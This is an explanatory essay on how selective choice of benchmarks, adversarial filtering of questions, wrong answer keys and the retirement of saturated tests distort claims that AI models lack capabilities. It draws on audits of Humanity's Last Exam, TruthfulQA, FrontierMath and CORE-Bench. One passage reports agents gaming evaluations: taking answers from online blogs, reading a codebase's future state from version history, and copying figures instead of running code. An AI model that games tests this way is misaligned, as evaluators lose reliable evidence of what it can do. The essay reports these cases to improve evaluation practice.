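# How Selective Choice of Unsaturated Benchmarks Distorts Judgments about AI Capability Limits

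## What does it mean to say that a model lacks a capacity?

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. Researchers run an AI model on the tasks and publish its score, which readers take as information about what the model can do. Developers advertise high scores, and people cite low scores to argue that AI models cannot plan, for example, or cannot learn a new rule from a few examples. A capability-limit claim is a statement that a model, or a whole class of models, lacks some capacity. Whether such a claim follows from a low score depends on what produced the score and on how the person citing it chose that benchmark from the many available.

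### How a benchmark produces a score

*Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, 2025) traces the word "benchmark" to land surveying, where a bench mark was a groove that held a levelling rod at a known height. An AI benchmark consists mainly of a test dataset, which pairs each input with a desired output, and a metric, which turns the model's outputs into a number.

*CORE-Bench Hard*, which is on a leaderboard hosted at Princeton University, is a typical modern benchmark. It tests agents, meaning language models that work in a loop and can use tools such as a command line. The agent receives the code of a published scientific paper and must install the software, run it, and answer questions about the results. A program checks the answers against expected values, and the score is the share of tasks the agent gets right.

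Jo and Wilson (2026), in *Position*, point out that averaging scores assumes a theory of ability. It treats every question as equally informative and every error as random noise. The noise alone can be large. With $n$ tasks and a score of $s$, the standard error is roughly $\sqrt{s(1-s)/n}$. The published CORE-Bench Hard scores are nearly all multiples of 1/45, which implies 45 tasks. A score of 42% therefore has a standard error of about 7 percentage points and a 95% interval from about 28% to 57%.

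A benchmark's floor is the score that a model with none of the relevant ability would get, which is zero if it must write out an answer and about 25% on multiple-choice questions with four options. The ceiling is the highest score that a perfect model could get, and faulty questions or a faulty answer key can push it below 100%. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of a popular software repair benchmark. OpenAI examined the 27.6% of tasks that models often failed and found that at least 59.4% of those, or about 16% of the whole benchmark, had tests that reject correct solutions. When the best score rose only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, models may have been much closer to the benchmark's ceiling than to any limit of their own ability.

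A benchmark is saturated when the best models score so close to the maximum that it no longer separates them, and unsaturated when they still score well below the maximum. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) calls a benchmark stagnated when the top models cluster at a low score. This can happen because the models share a weakness, but also because of noise, defective questions, or a test too coarse to detect differences between them.

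### Three claims from one score

In late 2025 the leaderboard's operators ran Claude Opus 4.5, then a new model from the AI company Anthropic, on CORE-Bench Hard, and it scored 42%. A reader could draw three conclusions from this score, each stronger than the last. The *setup claim* is that this model, with this software around it, failed 26 of these 45 tasks. The *model claim* is that Opus 4.5 lacks the capacity to reproduce scientific results from code. The *class claim* is that language models as such cannot do it.

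A later result creates a problem for all three. The researcher Nicholas Carlini ran the same model on the same tasks in a different harness, the software that sets a model's memory, tools and prompts during a test. *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)* reports that the score rose from 42% to 78%. The operators then checked the remaining failures by hand. They accepted correct answers that the automatic grader had rejected and dropped one task that could no longer be completed because its data had gone offline, which raised the score to 95%.

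The step from 78% to 95% shows that a setup claim needs correct grading as well as a number. Some graders are very literal. *Act As a Real Researcher* (2026), a suite of benchmarks for research agents, documents a model that rightly refused a task in words the grader's text pattern did not cover, and another that gave a correct diagnosis without the section headings the grader required. Both scored zero. Grading mistakes like these are easy to miss while models are weak. When the CORE-Bench team built their test, the top score was around 20%, and few agents got far enough to produce a correct answer in an unexpected form.

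The jump from 42% to 78% bears on the model claim because the model had not changed, and chance is an unlikely explanation for a gap of more than three standard errors. The older Opus 4.1 did worse in the second harness, scoring 42% against 51% in the original. Running every model in one standard harness therefore doesn't guarantee a fair comparison, because a harness that suits one model can lower another's score.

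Saying that a model has a capacity means roughly that, under some reasonable conditions, it succeeds reliably by actually doing the task. Saying that it lacks the capacity means that no such conditions exist. One good setup can therefore be enough to show that a model has a capacity, but showing that it lacks one requires a search through prompts, tools, harnesses and computing budgets, and a setup that nobody tried could still prove the conclusion wrong.

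Saying that a model lacks a capacity also requires evidence that the model reached the step that depends on it. *Beyond End-to-End Success* (2026), a study of security agents on long tasks, tested whether agents could reuse something they had obtained earlier in the task. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash appeared to be bad at this. Checkpoints showed that it usually failed to obtain what it was supposed to reuse, so its final failures were little evidence about its ability to reuse it.

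A claim that a whole class of models lacks a capacity needs a reason that covers models nobody has tested, such as a proof or a mechanism that all of them share. Failed tests are not enough, however many there are, because the next model may have more training or a different harness. *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (Millière and Rathkopf, 2024) discusses a good candidate for such a reason. Theorists have proved that transformers, the network design behind most language models, cannot solve many step-by-step problems in a single pass through the network, which is what a model does when it has to answer at once. But if the model may write out intermediate steps, each step extends the range of problems it can in theory solve. The theorem therefore supports only the claim that transformers cannot solve these problems in a single pass.

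### Competence and performance

A student may fail to solve a mathematics problem in her head, then solve it immediately with pen and paper. She could do the mathematics all along but couldn't keep track of the steps without writing them down.

Cognitive scientists describe such cases with the distinction between competence and performance, which the linguist Noam Chomsky introduced in 1965. *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (Firestone, 2020) applies a version of it to machines, in which competence is what a system knows and performance is what it does when tested. Millière and Rathkopf avoid the word "know", which many people would not apply to software. They define competence as the computational capacity to meet a standard of success under ideal conditions, and performance as how closely behaviour meets that standard in the actual test.

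Psychologists test this distinction experimentally, so it doesn't have to become an excuse for every failure. Babies drop their toys as if they had no idea that things fall, but they may just have poor control of their hands. To separate the two explanations, researchers used a test that didn't involve the hands. They showed infants objects that either rested on a surface or floated in mid-air, and the infants stared longer at the floating ones, as if surprised. The same method can also provide evidence that a capacity is missing. Chimpanzees raised among people don't learn to speak, but they may simply have the wrong vocal tract. So researchers raised a chimpanzee, Nim Chimpsky, with sign language. He learned some signs and short phrases but never acquired the grammar. Firestone argues that this second failure is far stronger evidence of a missing capacity than the first, because the experimenters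 had already ruled out the most obvious alternative explanation.

When a language model fails a test of a capacity it has, the cause is often a side demand, which is a difficulty in the task unrelated to that capacity. Hu and Frank (2024), in *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, use arithmetic to distinguish side demands from ordinary difficulty. Larger numbers make an arithmetic test harder, while putting the same sums in a story adds a side demand because the model must also interpret the story.

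They then measured how side demands affected scores. For grammar, they either asked the model to reply "1" or "2" to say which of two sentences was more correct, or compared the probabilities it assigned to the two sentences. For analogies and trick problems, the model either had to write the answer or only had to assign the right answer a higher probability than the wrong ones. Across four domains, the methods with more side demands gave lower scores, and the gap was widest for models with fewer parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network) and less training. So when a bigger model beats a smaller one on a benchmark, part of the difference may be skill at handling the format.

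People don't always agree on what counts as a side demand. One group of researchers reported that language models match or beat the average person at letter-string analogies, where the task is to work out how one string changed and apply the same change to another. A second group shuffled the alphabet, saw scores drop, and concluded that the models have no general capacity for analogy. The first group replied that the shuffled version requires counting positions in an unfamiliar order, which the models did badly without a tool for running code. Millière and Rathkopf side with this reply, at least as a possibility. No score can settle whether keeping track of positions is part of analogical reasoning or a separate skill that the puzzle happens to need. But if the reply is right, scores should recover when the models are given a tool for counting and the analogy is left unchanged. Anyone who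 blames a side demand needs an experiment like this, because otherwise the same defence could explain away any failure.

Some failures still look like missing capacities after other explanations have been checked, at least for a while. Firestone's machine example was an experiment in which image-recognition networks had to judge whether two shapes were the same or different. Nine networks performed at or near chance. On one problem that people learn from six examples, the best network was no better than chance after a million. Acuity, answer format and choice of images did not seem to explain the failure, so Firestone accepted the difference as a deep one for these networks. The original experimenters had gone further and claimed a "fundamental inability" of feedforward networks in general, which is a claim about a whole class of models. A footnote in Firestone's article cites a different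 design that handled the problem by inefficient brute force.

### Why failure and success weigh differently

Success can also mislead, because a model can cheat on a test and pass without having the ability being tested. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) collects cases from the step-by-step records of agents at work. Some agents found the answers to hacking challenges in online blogs. Others read the future state of a codebase from its version history, or copied a paper's figures from a text file when they were supposed to run the code. Some failures in the same records were equally poor evidence of ability. Tool errors accounted for more than half of the failed tasks in some evaluations, and graders counted refusals as wrong answers.

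Educational testing expresses both problems with two probabilities, and Jo and Wilson apply this approach to AI. Each question has a slip probability $s$, the chance that someone with the required skills gets it wrong, and a guess probability $g$, the chance that someone without them gets it right, by luck or by a shortcut. By Bayes' rule, a failure multiplies the odds that the model lacks the skills by $(1-g)/s$, and a success multiplies the odds that it has them by $(1-s)/g$.

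Suppose, with invented but plausible figures, that a model with the needed skill still fails a long agent task 40% of the time ($s = 0.40$) because so much in the setup can go wrong, and that a model without the skill succeeds by luck 1% of the time ($g = 0.01$). One failure then multiplies the odds that the model lacks the skill by about 2.5, while one success multiplies the odds that it has the skill by 60. On a well-made multiple-choice test with $s = 0.05$ and $g = 0.25$, the multipliers are 15 for a failure and roughly 4 for a success. If the answers to the agent task leak onto the internet and $g$ rises to 50%, a success there is almost no evidence of the skill. How much a failure shows therefore depends on the task. It is weak evidence where slips are common, as they are in the long, tool-heavy tasks on which current models still score low.

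Adding more questions helps less than one might expect, because the errors of AI systems are systematic, as Jo and Wilson stress, and change together when the phrasing, settings or context changes. Ten independent failures that each multiplied the odds by 2.5 would together multiply them by several thousand. But if the 40% is the chance that the harness lacks a tool every task requires, all ten failures have one cause and together are no stronger evidence than one failure.

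An evaluator who handles all this correctly for one benchmark still has to ask why that benchmark is under discussion. Suppose a model has the capacities that 100 benchmarks are meant to measure, and each benchmark has a 5% chance of some defect that drags the score down. About five will show low scores. Anyone arguing that the model lacks something will quote one of those five, because the other 95 don't support the argument. This is a selection effect, a bias that arises when the choice of cases to examine depends on their outcomes. Selection also happens before anyone starts arguing. Test builders sometimes keep questions because a model got them wrong, and people stop discussing solved benchmarks (nearly half of the 60 that Akhtar and colleagues examined showed saturation). The low scores that people quote, from the ARC-AGI puzzle tests or elsewhere, are therefore not a random sample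 of the scores that models get.

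## What does a low score mean when the questions were kept because models failed them?

Once a benchmark is saturated, test builders need a harder one. They can make one at almost no cost by deleting the questions that models get right, whereas writing thousands of new questions is expensive. Adversarial filtering means building a test by keeping the questions that a chosen model, called the adversary model, gets wrong.

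### Two ways to collect failures

The first way starts from a pool of existing questions. In the crudest version, the builder runs the adversary model on the pool and deletes every question the model answers correctly. AFLite, a widely used algorithm from 2020, first uses the adversary model to turn each question into a list of numbers, the model's internal representation of the text. It then trains many simple classifiers to predict the answer from those numbers, each on a random part of the pool, and tests each one on questions it was not trained on. It deletes the questions that a large enough share of the classifiers get right, then repeats the process on the remaining questions until there are few left to delete.

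The second way is to test questions on a model while people write them. A writer submits a question, sees at once whether the model can answer it, and keeps revising until the model fails. ANLI, a language-understanding test from 2020, used this method in three rounds, each time against a model trained on the data from earlier rounds. *Benchmarks in Leipzig* (2026), a collection of mathematics questions, uses a mild version. Contributors try each question on five models, and the organisers accept it only if at most three of them solve it.

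### Why any imperfect model can score zero

Bowman (2021), in *The Dangers of Underclaiming*, explains why a low score on such a test is weak evidence about a model's ability. If a model makes any mistakes at all, someone can collect them into a test on which it will score zero. This is true whether the model is wrong 60% of the time or 1% of the time, so the zero doesn't distinguish between the two. Models similar enough to the one whose mistakes were collected should also do badly, whatever their ability.

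The argument applies to people too. Annotators often disagree about what a sentence implies, and benchmark builders usually choose the correct answer by majority vote. Even a careful, well-qualified person will sometimes be in the minority, and would score 0% on a test made only of those cases. Bowman concludes that absolute scores on such tests are meaningless as measures of capability, though he treats the ranking of models as a largely separate question.

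Researchers have often missed this. Bowman found papers that cited low scores on ANLI as evidence that language models ignore negation, or that numerical reasoning is hard for them, without mentioning how the test's builders had collected the questions. (He also criticises authors who cite the failures of outdated models as if they were current.)

The argument is strongest when the search for failures is unlimited. If a writer fools a model on the first try every time, that suggests a weakness, and if she needs a thousand tries, that suggests the opposite. But the model scores about zero in both cases, because the filtered test leaves out how hard the failures were to find.

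### What 18 adversary models did to the same four tests

Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, measured how much the choice of adversary matters. They filtered four previously unfiltered language tests with a version of AFLite, using each of 18 models in turn as the adversary. The classifiers that decided which test questions to delete never trained on those questions. The team then scored all 18 models on every filtered version. The largest model had only 1.5 billion parameters, so the scores are out of date, but the effect of filtering is still of interest because the models being scored stayed the same while the adversary changed.

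On MNLI, which asks whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, most models scored between 80% and 90% before filtering. After filtering with the strongest adversary, no model scored above 45%, where guessing gives about 33%. A reader who saw only the scores after filtering might conclude that these models could barely tell whether one sentence follows from another.

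The rankings also became unstable. On filtered MNLI, all the models scored between roughly 35% and 45%, so a difference of a few questions could move a model several places. A model built on the same pretrained base as the adversary typically fell several places, and its rank never improved. On three of the four tests, the weakest models did slightly better as the adversary got stronger, perhaps because the filter had removed the questions that only strong models could answer.

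ANLI clearly shows the extra penalty for models related to the one used as the adversary. The adversary in its second and third rounds was RoBERTa-Large. Phang and colleagues trained a fresh copy of RoBERTa-Large on ordinary data, and it scored well below chance on those rounds, so lack of ability can't be the whole explanation.

Five annotators had labelled each MNLI question, and the stronger the adversary model used to filter the questions, the less the annotators had agreed on those that remained. Some of the remaining questions may be hard, while others may be ambiguous or mislabelled. Phang and colleagues could not tell which were which.

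### How filtering collects wrong answer keys

Keeping only the questions a model failed turns a small rate of answer-key errors into a large one. Suppose 2% of a pool of 10,000 questions have wrong keys, and a model correctly answers 90% of the other 9,800. It misses 980 of those, and it is also marked wrong on the 200 miskeyed questions, assuming its answers never happen to match the wrong keys. The filtered set then has 1,180 questions, and 17% of them have wrong keys, so a flawless model would score 83%.

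In general, if $m$ is the share of wrong keys in the pool and $a$ is the adversary's accuracy on sound questions, the share of wrong keys in the filtered test is

$$\frac{m}{m + (1-m)(1-a)}.$$

This gets worse as models improve. If the adversary correctly answers 99% of the sound questions, only 98 of them remain, along with the same 200 bad ones. Two thirds of the test is then miskeyed, so a flawless model scores 33%.

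Requiring several models to fail raises the share of bad questions further. If a second model solves half of the 980 sound questions that the first one missed, 490 remain. The questions with wrong answer keys all stay, because a model that answers them correctly is marked wrong, so the bad share rises from 17% to 29%.

Something similar happens with real answer keys. EconoTimes' *Preprint Finds 63 Incorrect MMLU Answer Keys Among 69 Disputed Questions* (2026) reports that Liang Yue and Eric Vance ran 12 models on 5,406 questions from MMLU, an older multiple-choice exam. The 63 wrong keys made up about 1.2% of all the questions but 91% of the 69 disputed ones. A "hard MMLU" built from the disputed questions would therefore mostly measure how often models agree with wrong answers.

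Not every collection of shared failures is this bad. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a study of statistics exams, flagged each multiple-choice question that at most one model got right. A manual check found two questions with wrong answer keys, both in one high-school exam. The other flagged questions with near-zero scores were difficult, depended on an image, or referred to other questions that the models weren't given. The last kind reflects a fault in the test setup, but a filter that selects for model failures keeps those questions too.

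### How filtering collects bad luck

The 980 sound questions in the example have a different problem. Suppose the model has no particular gaps and answers one question in ten wrong at random. Tested again on the 980, it would get 90% of them right, or 882. Its score on the whole filtered test would rise from zero to 75%, although the model had not changed. Statisticians call this regression to the mean. Cases picked for an extreme result look more ordinary the next time if that result was partly luck.

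At the other extreme, the model may have fixed gaps, so that it always fails the same questions. Then it would score zero on the retest as well. If $p$ is the model's chance of getting a given question right, and $E$ stands for the average over the sound questions in the pool, its expected score when retested on the ones it failed is

$$\frac{E[p(1-p)]}{E[1-p]}.$$

This gives 90% when $p$ is 0.9 for every question, and zero when $p$ is always either 0 or 1. Real models fall somewhere between, and finding out where requires repeated attempts at the same questions.

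*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested models repeatedly on 544 prompts that people find easy, arranged in families of four close variants. The top five models got 96% to 98% of single attempts right. They scored 100% when one success was enough for a family to count, but averaged only 85.8% when they had to succeed consistently across repeats and variants. The strongest models fail on these prompts quite often, but there are few families that they always fail. A test made from their single failures would therefore mostly contain questions they can answer.

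A benchmark builder can reduce this effect by asking the model each question several times and keeping only the questions it always fails. Using several adversary models also helps, at least if they don't make chance errors on the same questions. Both steps leave in questions with wrong answer keys and make them a larger share of the remaining set, so someone has to check the answers by hand.

### TruthfulQA and BIG-Bench Hard

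*TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) tests whether language models repeat popular misconceptions. The researchers wrote questions that some people would answer falsely, tried them on the largest version of OpenAI's GPT-3, and dropped most of those it got right, which left 437. They then used what they had learned about the model's errors to write 380 more, without testing them. On the full set, GPT-3 answered about 20% of questions truthfully with the prompt used for filtering, and 58% with a prompt that told it to be careful and truthful. A human scored 94%. The low score therefore depended heavily on the prompt, even for the model used to filter the questions.

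TruthfulQA's best-known finding was that larger models were less truthful. Filtering could have produced this result within the GPT-3 family, because the largest GPT-3 model was used to filter the questions. The same pattern in the separate GPT-Neo/J family is better evidence. There, the largest model was 17% less truthful than one 60 times smaller. The trend didn't last, however. In 2023 OpenAI reported that GPT-4 scored about 60% on a multiple-choice version, well above its earlier models.

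BIG-Bench Hard applies the same idea to whole tasks. In *Challenging BIG-Bench Tasks and Whether Chain-of-Thought Can Solve Them*, Suzgun, Scales and colleagues (2022) started with more than 200 tasks. They set aside unsuitable ones, such as those with too few examples or no human scores, and kept 23 on which no published model result had beaten the average human rater. The models behind those results had to answer immediately. When the team asked OpenAI's Codex to write out its reasoning first, its average score rose from 56.6% to 73.9%. That was above the raters' overall average of 67.7%, and Codex beat the raters' average on 17 of the 23 tasks.

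Changing the prompt was enough to close much of the gap between models and human raters that had been used to select BIG-Bench Hard's tasks. By June 2024, Anthropic was reporting a score of 93.1% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Researchers at Google DeepMind then built BIG-Bench Extra Hard and made its tasks harder until two reference models scored below 70% on each, so the new low scores also came from a selection rule.

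### Humanity's Last Exam

The most prominent recent case is Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 questions written by experts in dozens of subjects. The University of Sydney (2026) described it to the public as a test of what current AI systems cannot do, giving examples such as how many paired tendons a certain bone supports in a hummingbird. That description is roughly right for the models used in screening, because the exam's builders selected questions that those models failed.

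Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025), in *Humanity's Last Exam*, tested every submitted question on several leading models, including OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1, before sending it to human reviewers. If the question called for an exact answer, every model had to get it wrong. For multiple-choice questions, the main text requires the models to do worse on average than random guessing, while the appendix allows one model to be right, in case it guessed. Contributors made more than 70,000 attempts, and about 13,000 reached human review.

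At the exam's launch, GPT-4o scored about 3% and o1 under 10%. The scores were above zero because the models answered a few questions correctly on a second run, which Phan and colleagues attributed to noise. They warned readers not to treat small changes near zero as progress. The low retest scores suggest that bad luck accounted for little of the original failure. DeepSeek-R1, which was not used in the screening, scored within a percentage point of o1 on the text-only questions. This suggests that the questions were hard for that generation of models generally, not just for the models used to screen them.

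But some of those failures were due to errors in the exam. Reviewers did not have to verify an answer fully if doing so would take more than a few minutes. In later checks by the exam's builders, experts disagreed with 15.4% of the answers, and with about 18% in a subset on biology, chemistry and health. According to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*, FutureHouse, a company that builds research agents, found that published literature contradicted about 29% of the chemistry and biology answers it checked. FutureHouse blamed the incentive to write questions that models fail. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) reports 16 wrong or unphysical reference answers among 99 physics questions that its team reviewed closely.

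The largest audit is by Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *HLE-Verified*, from Alibaba and its Qwen team. They passed 668 questions as they stood, repaired 1,143, and marked 689 as uncertain. Many of the repairs fixed only the reference explanation, which doesn't affect a model's score. To see the effect on scores, the team retested models on the text-only questions where they had changed the question or the answer:

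| Model | Repaired questions, before | Repaired questions, after | All questions, before | All questions, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 19.0% | 48.9% | 40.4% | 48.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 20.0% | 50.2% | 39.0% | 46.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 14.4% | 52.5% | 33.4% | 43.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 7.9% | 47.5% | 24.9% | 36.4% |
| Grok 4.1 | 8.3% | 43.1% | 19.9% | 29.0% |

GPT-5.2 gained 38 points on the repaired questions and 10 points overall, which implies that the repairs covered about a quarter of the text-only exam. The other models' gains imply a similar share. The invented example predicts this kind of concentration, although some repairs may only have clarified a vague question or fixed a formatting mistake. After the repairs, every model in the table did better on the once-faulty questions than on the exam as a whole. Some of that difference may come from the repair process. Models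 proposed and checked corrections, so the new answers could be biased toward what models tend to say, although human experts made the final decisions.

Scores had risen a long way by 2026. Artificial Analysis' *Humanity's Last Exam Benchmark Leaderboard* lists Claude Fable 5 at 55.5% and Claude Opus 5 at 54.9% on 2,158 text-only questions. If between a sixth and a quarter of the questions are faulty, and Claude Fable 5 gets no credit for those, it answers between 67% and 74% of the sound ones correctly. Models sometimes match faulty answer keys, so the true figure is probably a few points lower. In November 2026, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* compared newer models on a version called HLE-Diamond and ranked Claude Fable 5.2 first and GPT-6.2 Astra second.

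The rise from under 10% to over 55% can't be mostly regression to the mean, because the screening models scored barely higher when retested. Within two years, later models were answering questions that earlier ones had reliably failed, so the launch scores did not show a limit of language models as a class. The narrower claim that the models of early 2025 could not answer most of these questions holds up fairly well once the faulty questions are excluded.

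### When a filtered test can still rank models

Filtering gives a test headroom, the room for scores to rise that is needed to measure improvement among the best models. A test that can't measure how able a model is may still show whether it is better than another. The table above supports this. The repairs raised the overall scores of all five models, which were released after the screening, by 8 to 12 points but left their order unchanged, so the exam's errors had distorted the level of the scores much more than the ranking.

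For this to work, the comparison has to exclude the adversary and closely related models, or at least flag their scores. Phang and colleagues recommend never using the adversary's score to measure how difficult a filtered test is. Deciding which models are closely related is harder now than in 2021, when researchers could see which pretrained base each model came from. Developers now train some models partly on other models' output, and a model trained on the adversary's output might repeat its mistakes even if another company built it.

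The scores also have to be well above chance, and the gaps between them have to be large enough for the number of questions. The scores on filtered MNLI met neither condition. On the two commonsense tests in the same experiment, most models still scored far above chance after filtering, and stronger models still tended to rank higher, though the exact order depended on the adversary.

Wrong answer keys harm a ranking less than a score, since they take points from every model. But they still shrink the differences between good models, and near the ceiling they can reverse the order, because a model gains a point on a wrongly keyed question by giving the same wrong answer as the key. A benchmark builder who can't check every answer should start with the questions that no model solved, since the worked example suggests that wrong keys are concentrated among them. Some failures on sound questions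 are also uninformative. Under the guidelines of *Benchmarks in Leipzig*, contributors should avoid questions that models fail only because they misread a symbol or haven't learned the source material.

A filtered score still doesn't measure how much a model can do. For that, a reader needs the score on the pool before filtering. On MNLI, models scored 80% to 90% on the full pool and at most 45% on the filtered questions. Tests with a model in the loop have no fixed pool, but their builders can report how many attempts the writers needed. For Humanity's Last Exam, roughly four in five attempts failed to get past the screening models. That rate isn't a clean measure of ability either, because writers may have submitted several versions of one question and chose topics they expected to be hard. But it comes from the same generation of models that later scored under 10% on the finished exam.

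## What happens to the overall picture when solved benchmarks are dropped?

Choosing which benchmarks to discuss can bias a judgment as much as choosing which questions to include in a benchmark. Evaluators have good reason to drop a saturated benchmark, but a person who then looks only at the benchmarks still in use misses many of the models' successes.

### How an average falls while every score rises

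Suppose evaluators use five benchmarks, and the best model scores 90, 70, 50, 30 and 10 on them, a mean of 50. A year later the best model scores 99, 92, 78, 55 and 28, and the mean is about 70. The evaluators then drop the two benchmarks with scores above 90 and add two new ones, on which the same model scores 10 and 5. The mean is now about 35, which is 15 points lower than a year earlier, even though the score on every original benchmark rose.

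Let $\bar{s}_t(P)$ be the mean score in year $t$ on a set of tests $P$, and let $P_1$ and $P_2$ be the sets in use in the two years. The change in the mean is then

$$\bar{s}_2(P_2)-\bar{s}_1(P_1)=[\bar{s}_2(P_1)-\bar{s}_1(P_1)]+[\bar{s}_2(P_2)-\bar{s}_2(P_1)].$$

The first bracket is the models' improvement on the old tests, here +20.4 points. The second is the effect of swapping tests, here −35.2 points. Only the first reflects progress, and calculating it requires someone to keep running the old tests. If no one does, one can compare scores on the tests used in both years. The example has three such tests, and their mean score rose from 30 to about 54.

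If evaluators keep replacing tests in this way, the mean score no longer shows how fast AI is improving. For example, scores on each test might rise steadily from 5, when evaluators add it, to 90, when they drop it. If the tests in use are spread evenly over that range, their mean score stays near 47.5 whether the rise takes five years or six months. Faster progress changes only how often evaluators need a new test.

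### How many benchmarks have stopped separating the best models?

Akhtar and colleagues looked for saturation in 60 text-only benchmarks, which they found mainly in developers' reports and widely cited papers. For each benchmark they took the highest score, $s_1$, and the fifth highest, $s_5$, and calculated an index

$$S=\exp\left[-\left(\frac{s_1-s_5}{\mathrm{SE}}\right)^2\right],$$

where SE is the standard error of the difference between the two scores. The index is close to 1 when the gap is small compared with the noise, and close to 0 when the gap is large. On 29 of the 60 benchmarks it was at least 0.7, which they count as high saturation, and on 14 of those it was at least 0.9.

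The index depends mainly on how tightly the top five models are bunched, so some of the 29 may have stagnated at low scores and be far from solved. "Nearly half" is also a rough figure because the count depends on how one estimates the noise. To stop a few huge benchmarks from dominating, Akhtar and colleagues calculated the standard error as if each benchmark had only the square root of its real number of questions. For a benchmark with 400 questions, a top score of 90% and a fifth-highest score of 85%, treating it as 20 questions gives an index of about 0.79, while using all 400 gives about 0.01. When they recalculated with the full numbers, the benchmarks kept roughly the same order, but only 18% stayed in the same one of five saturation bands.

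Older benchmarks were somewhat more likely to be saturated. The share was 55% among those more than five years old and 43% among those released within the past two years, but this trend was not statistically significant on its own. The 43% is perhaps more striking, because it means that many tests stop separating the best models within two years of release. When the team analysed all the properties together, age and the number of questions were the most consistent predictors of saturation. The effect of size is partly built into the index, because a smaller test has a larger standard error, which raises its score on the index.

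Keeping test questions private made no visible difference to saturation, but only four of the 60 benchmarks were private, which is too few to rule out a large effect. Benchmarks curated by experts were less saturated than others of similar age, but this evidence for expert curation is suggestive at best. Akhtar and colleagues give BIG-Bench Hard as an example of one that lasted, yet a model had come close to solving it by mid-2024. They also acknowledge that many leaderboards omit new models, which can make a solved test look unsolved.

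The sample has its own selection effect because it excludes benchmarks without a reasonably current leaderboard, and abandoned benchmarks are the most likely to lack one. Models may well have solved a larger share of all the benchmarks researchers have ever used than of those in the sample.

### FrontierMath

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, released the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath in November 2024, when older tests no longer separated the best models well. Those models solved under 2% of its problems. The mathematician Terence Tao thought AI might be unable to solve the hardest problems for several years, according to henry (2026) in *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4*, an article for the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI.

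Models improved quickly enough that Epoch added a harder level, Tier 4, in July 2025. Mathematics professors and postdocs wrote most of its 50 problems. They typically spent weeks on research, then turned the result into a question with a checkable answer. The top score at launch was about 5%, and Epoch wrote on its website that AI might not solve some of the problems for decades. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6%. It solved the only problem that no model had solved before, and Epoch declared the tier saturated.

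The two scores come from slightly different versions of the test. In a May 2026 notice in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4*, Epoch AI reported that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of all the problems. A month later, Epoch corrected 12 of the Tier 4 problems and removed 7, leaving 43, according to the changelog in its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*. These changes can explain only part of the rise. Even if the best model at launch had correctly answered all 12 problems that Epoch later corrected, and a faulty answer key had marked every one wrong, the model would have scored only about a third on the revised test.

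Epoch then added *FrontierMath Erdős*, in which Adamczewski and Bloom ask models to prove or disprove 68 open conjectures from a collection of problems named after the mathematician Paul Erdős. The models must write their proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check them. Bloom picked the 68 from 652 problems that were still open in August 2026, so they excluded any that an AI was known to have solved by then. With a budget of $300 per problem, GPT-6 Astra solved 3% and four other models solved none.

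Between 2024 and 2026, the newest FrontierMath tests went from problems with known answers to problems that no mathematician had solved. The top score on whichever test was newest was under 2% in 2024, about 5% in 2025 and 3% in 2026, so someone who followed only those scores might think that AI had made no progress in mathematics.

### Old failures that researchers still cite

People stop discussing benchmarks once they are solved, but they often keep discussing the failures of old models. Bowman traces one case to 2017, when Robin Jia and Percy Liang attacked SQuAD, a test in which a model answers questions about a passage of text. Their program added distracting text that misled models but not people. The best model's score fell from 81 to 39 under one version of the attack and to 50 under another, on a scale that gives partial credit for overlapping words.

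Two years later, XLNet-Base scored 69 and 77 under the same attacks, against 89 on the normal test. That is still a clear weakness, but the errors under attack had roughly halved since 2017. The 2017 models had learned the task from scratch, whereas XLNet had first trained on large amounts of general text. Yet researchers kept citing the 2017 result without saying which models it concerned. One award-winning 2020 paper used it to support a claim about "current deep learning systems".

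Bowman's other case is BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. He took a random sample of ten papers on the weaknesses of such models from a 2021 conference. Five studied only BERT, and none studied a model released after the summer of 2019. The median delay between a model's release and the paper about its weaknesses was nearly three years. (At another conference later that year it was two.)

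Researchers had sensible reasons to study older models, since careful analysis takes time and an older model lets them check that they can reproduce earlier findings. But the choice of model could reverse a conclusion. On one commonsense test, BERT did slightly worse than chance, while the newer DeBERTa scored 96%. The two models were similar enough that methods used on BERT would usually have worked on DeBERTa. A review of the literature from those years would have combined the successes of the newest models with the failures of models two or three years older, as if both described the same technology.

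### How far behind are the models in published papers?

In *Frontier Lag*, Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) measured this delay on a much larger scale. They searched OpenAlex, a database of research papers, for work on language models published between January 2022 and April 2026. They used a language model to sort the 112,303 results and found 18,574 papers that tested named models on practical tasks in fields such as medicine, law, education and coding.

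For each paper, they compared the most capable model tested with the most capable one publicly available at the time of the test. They measured capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks and sets OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, at 150. Across the 12,668 papers for which they could calculate the gap, the tested model trailed by a median of 10.45 points. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee gives GPT-6 Astra a score of 166. The median gap is therefore about two thirds of the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's leading model a year later.

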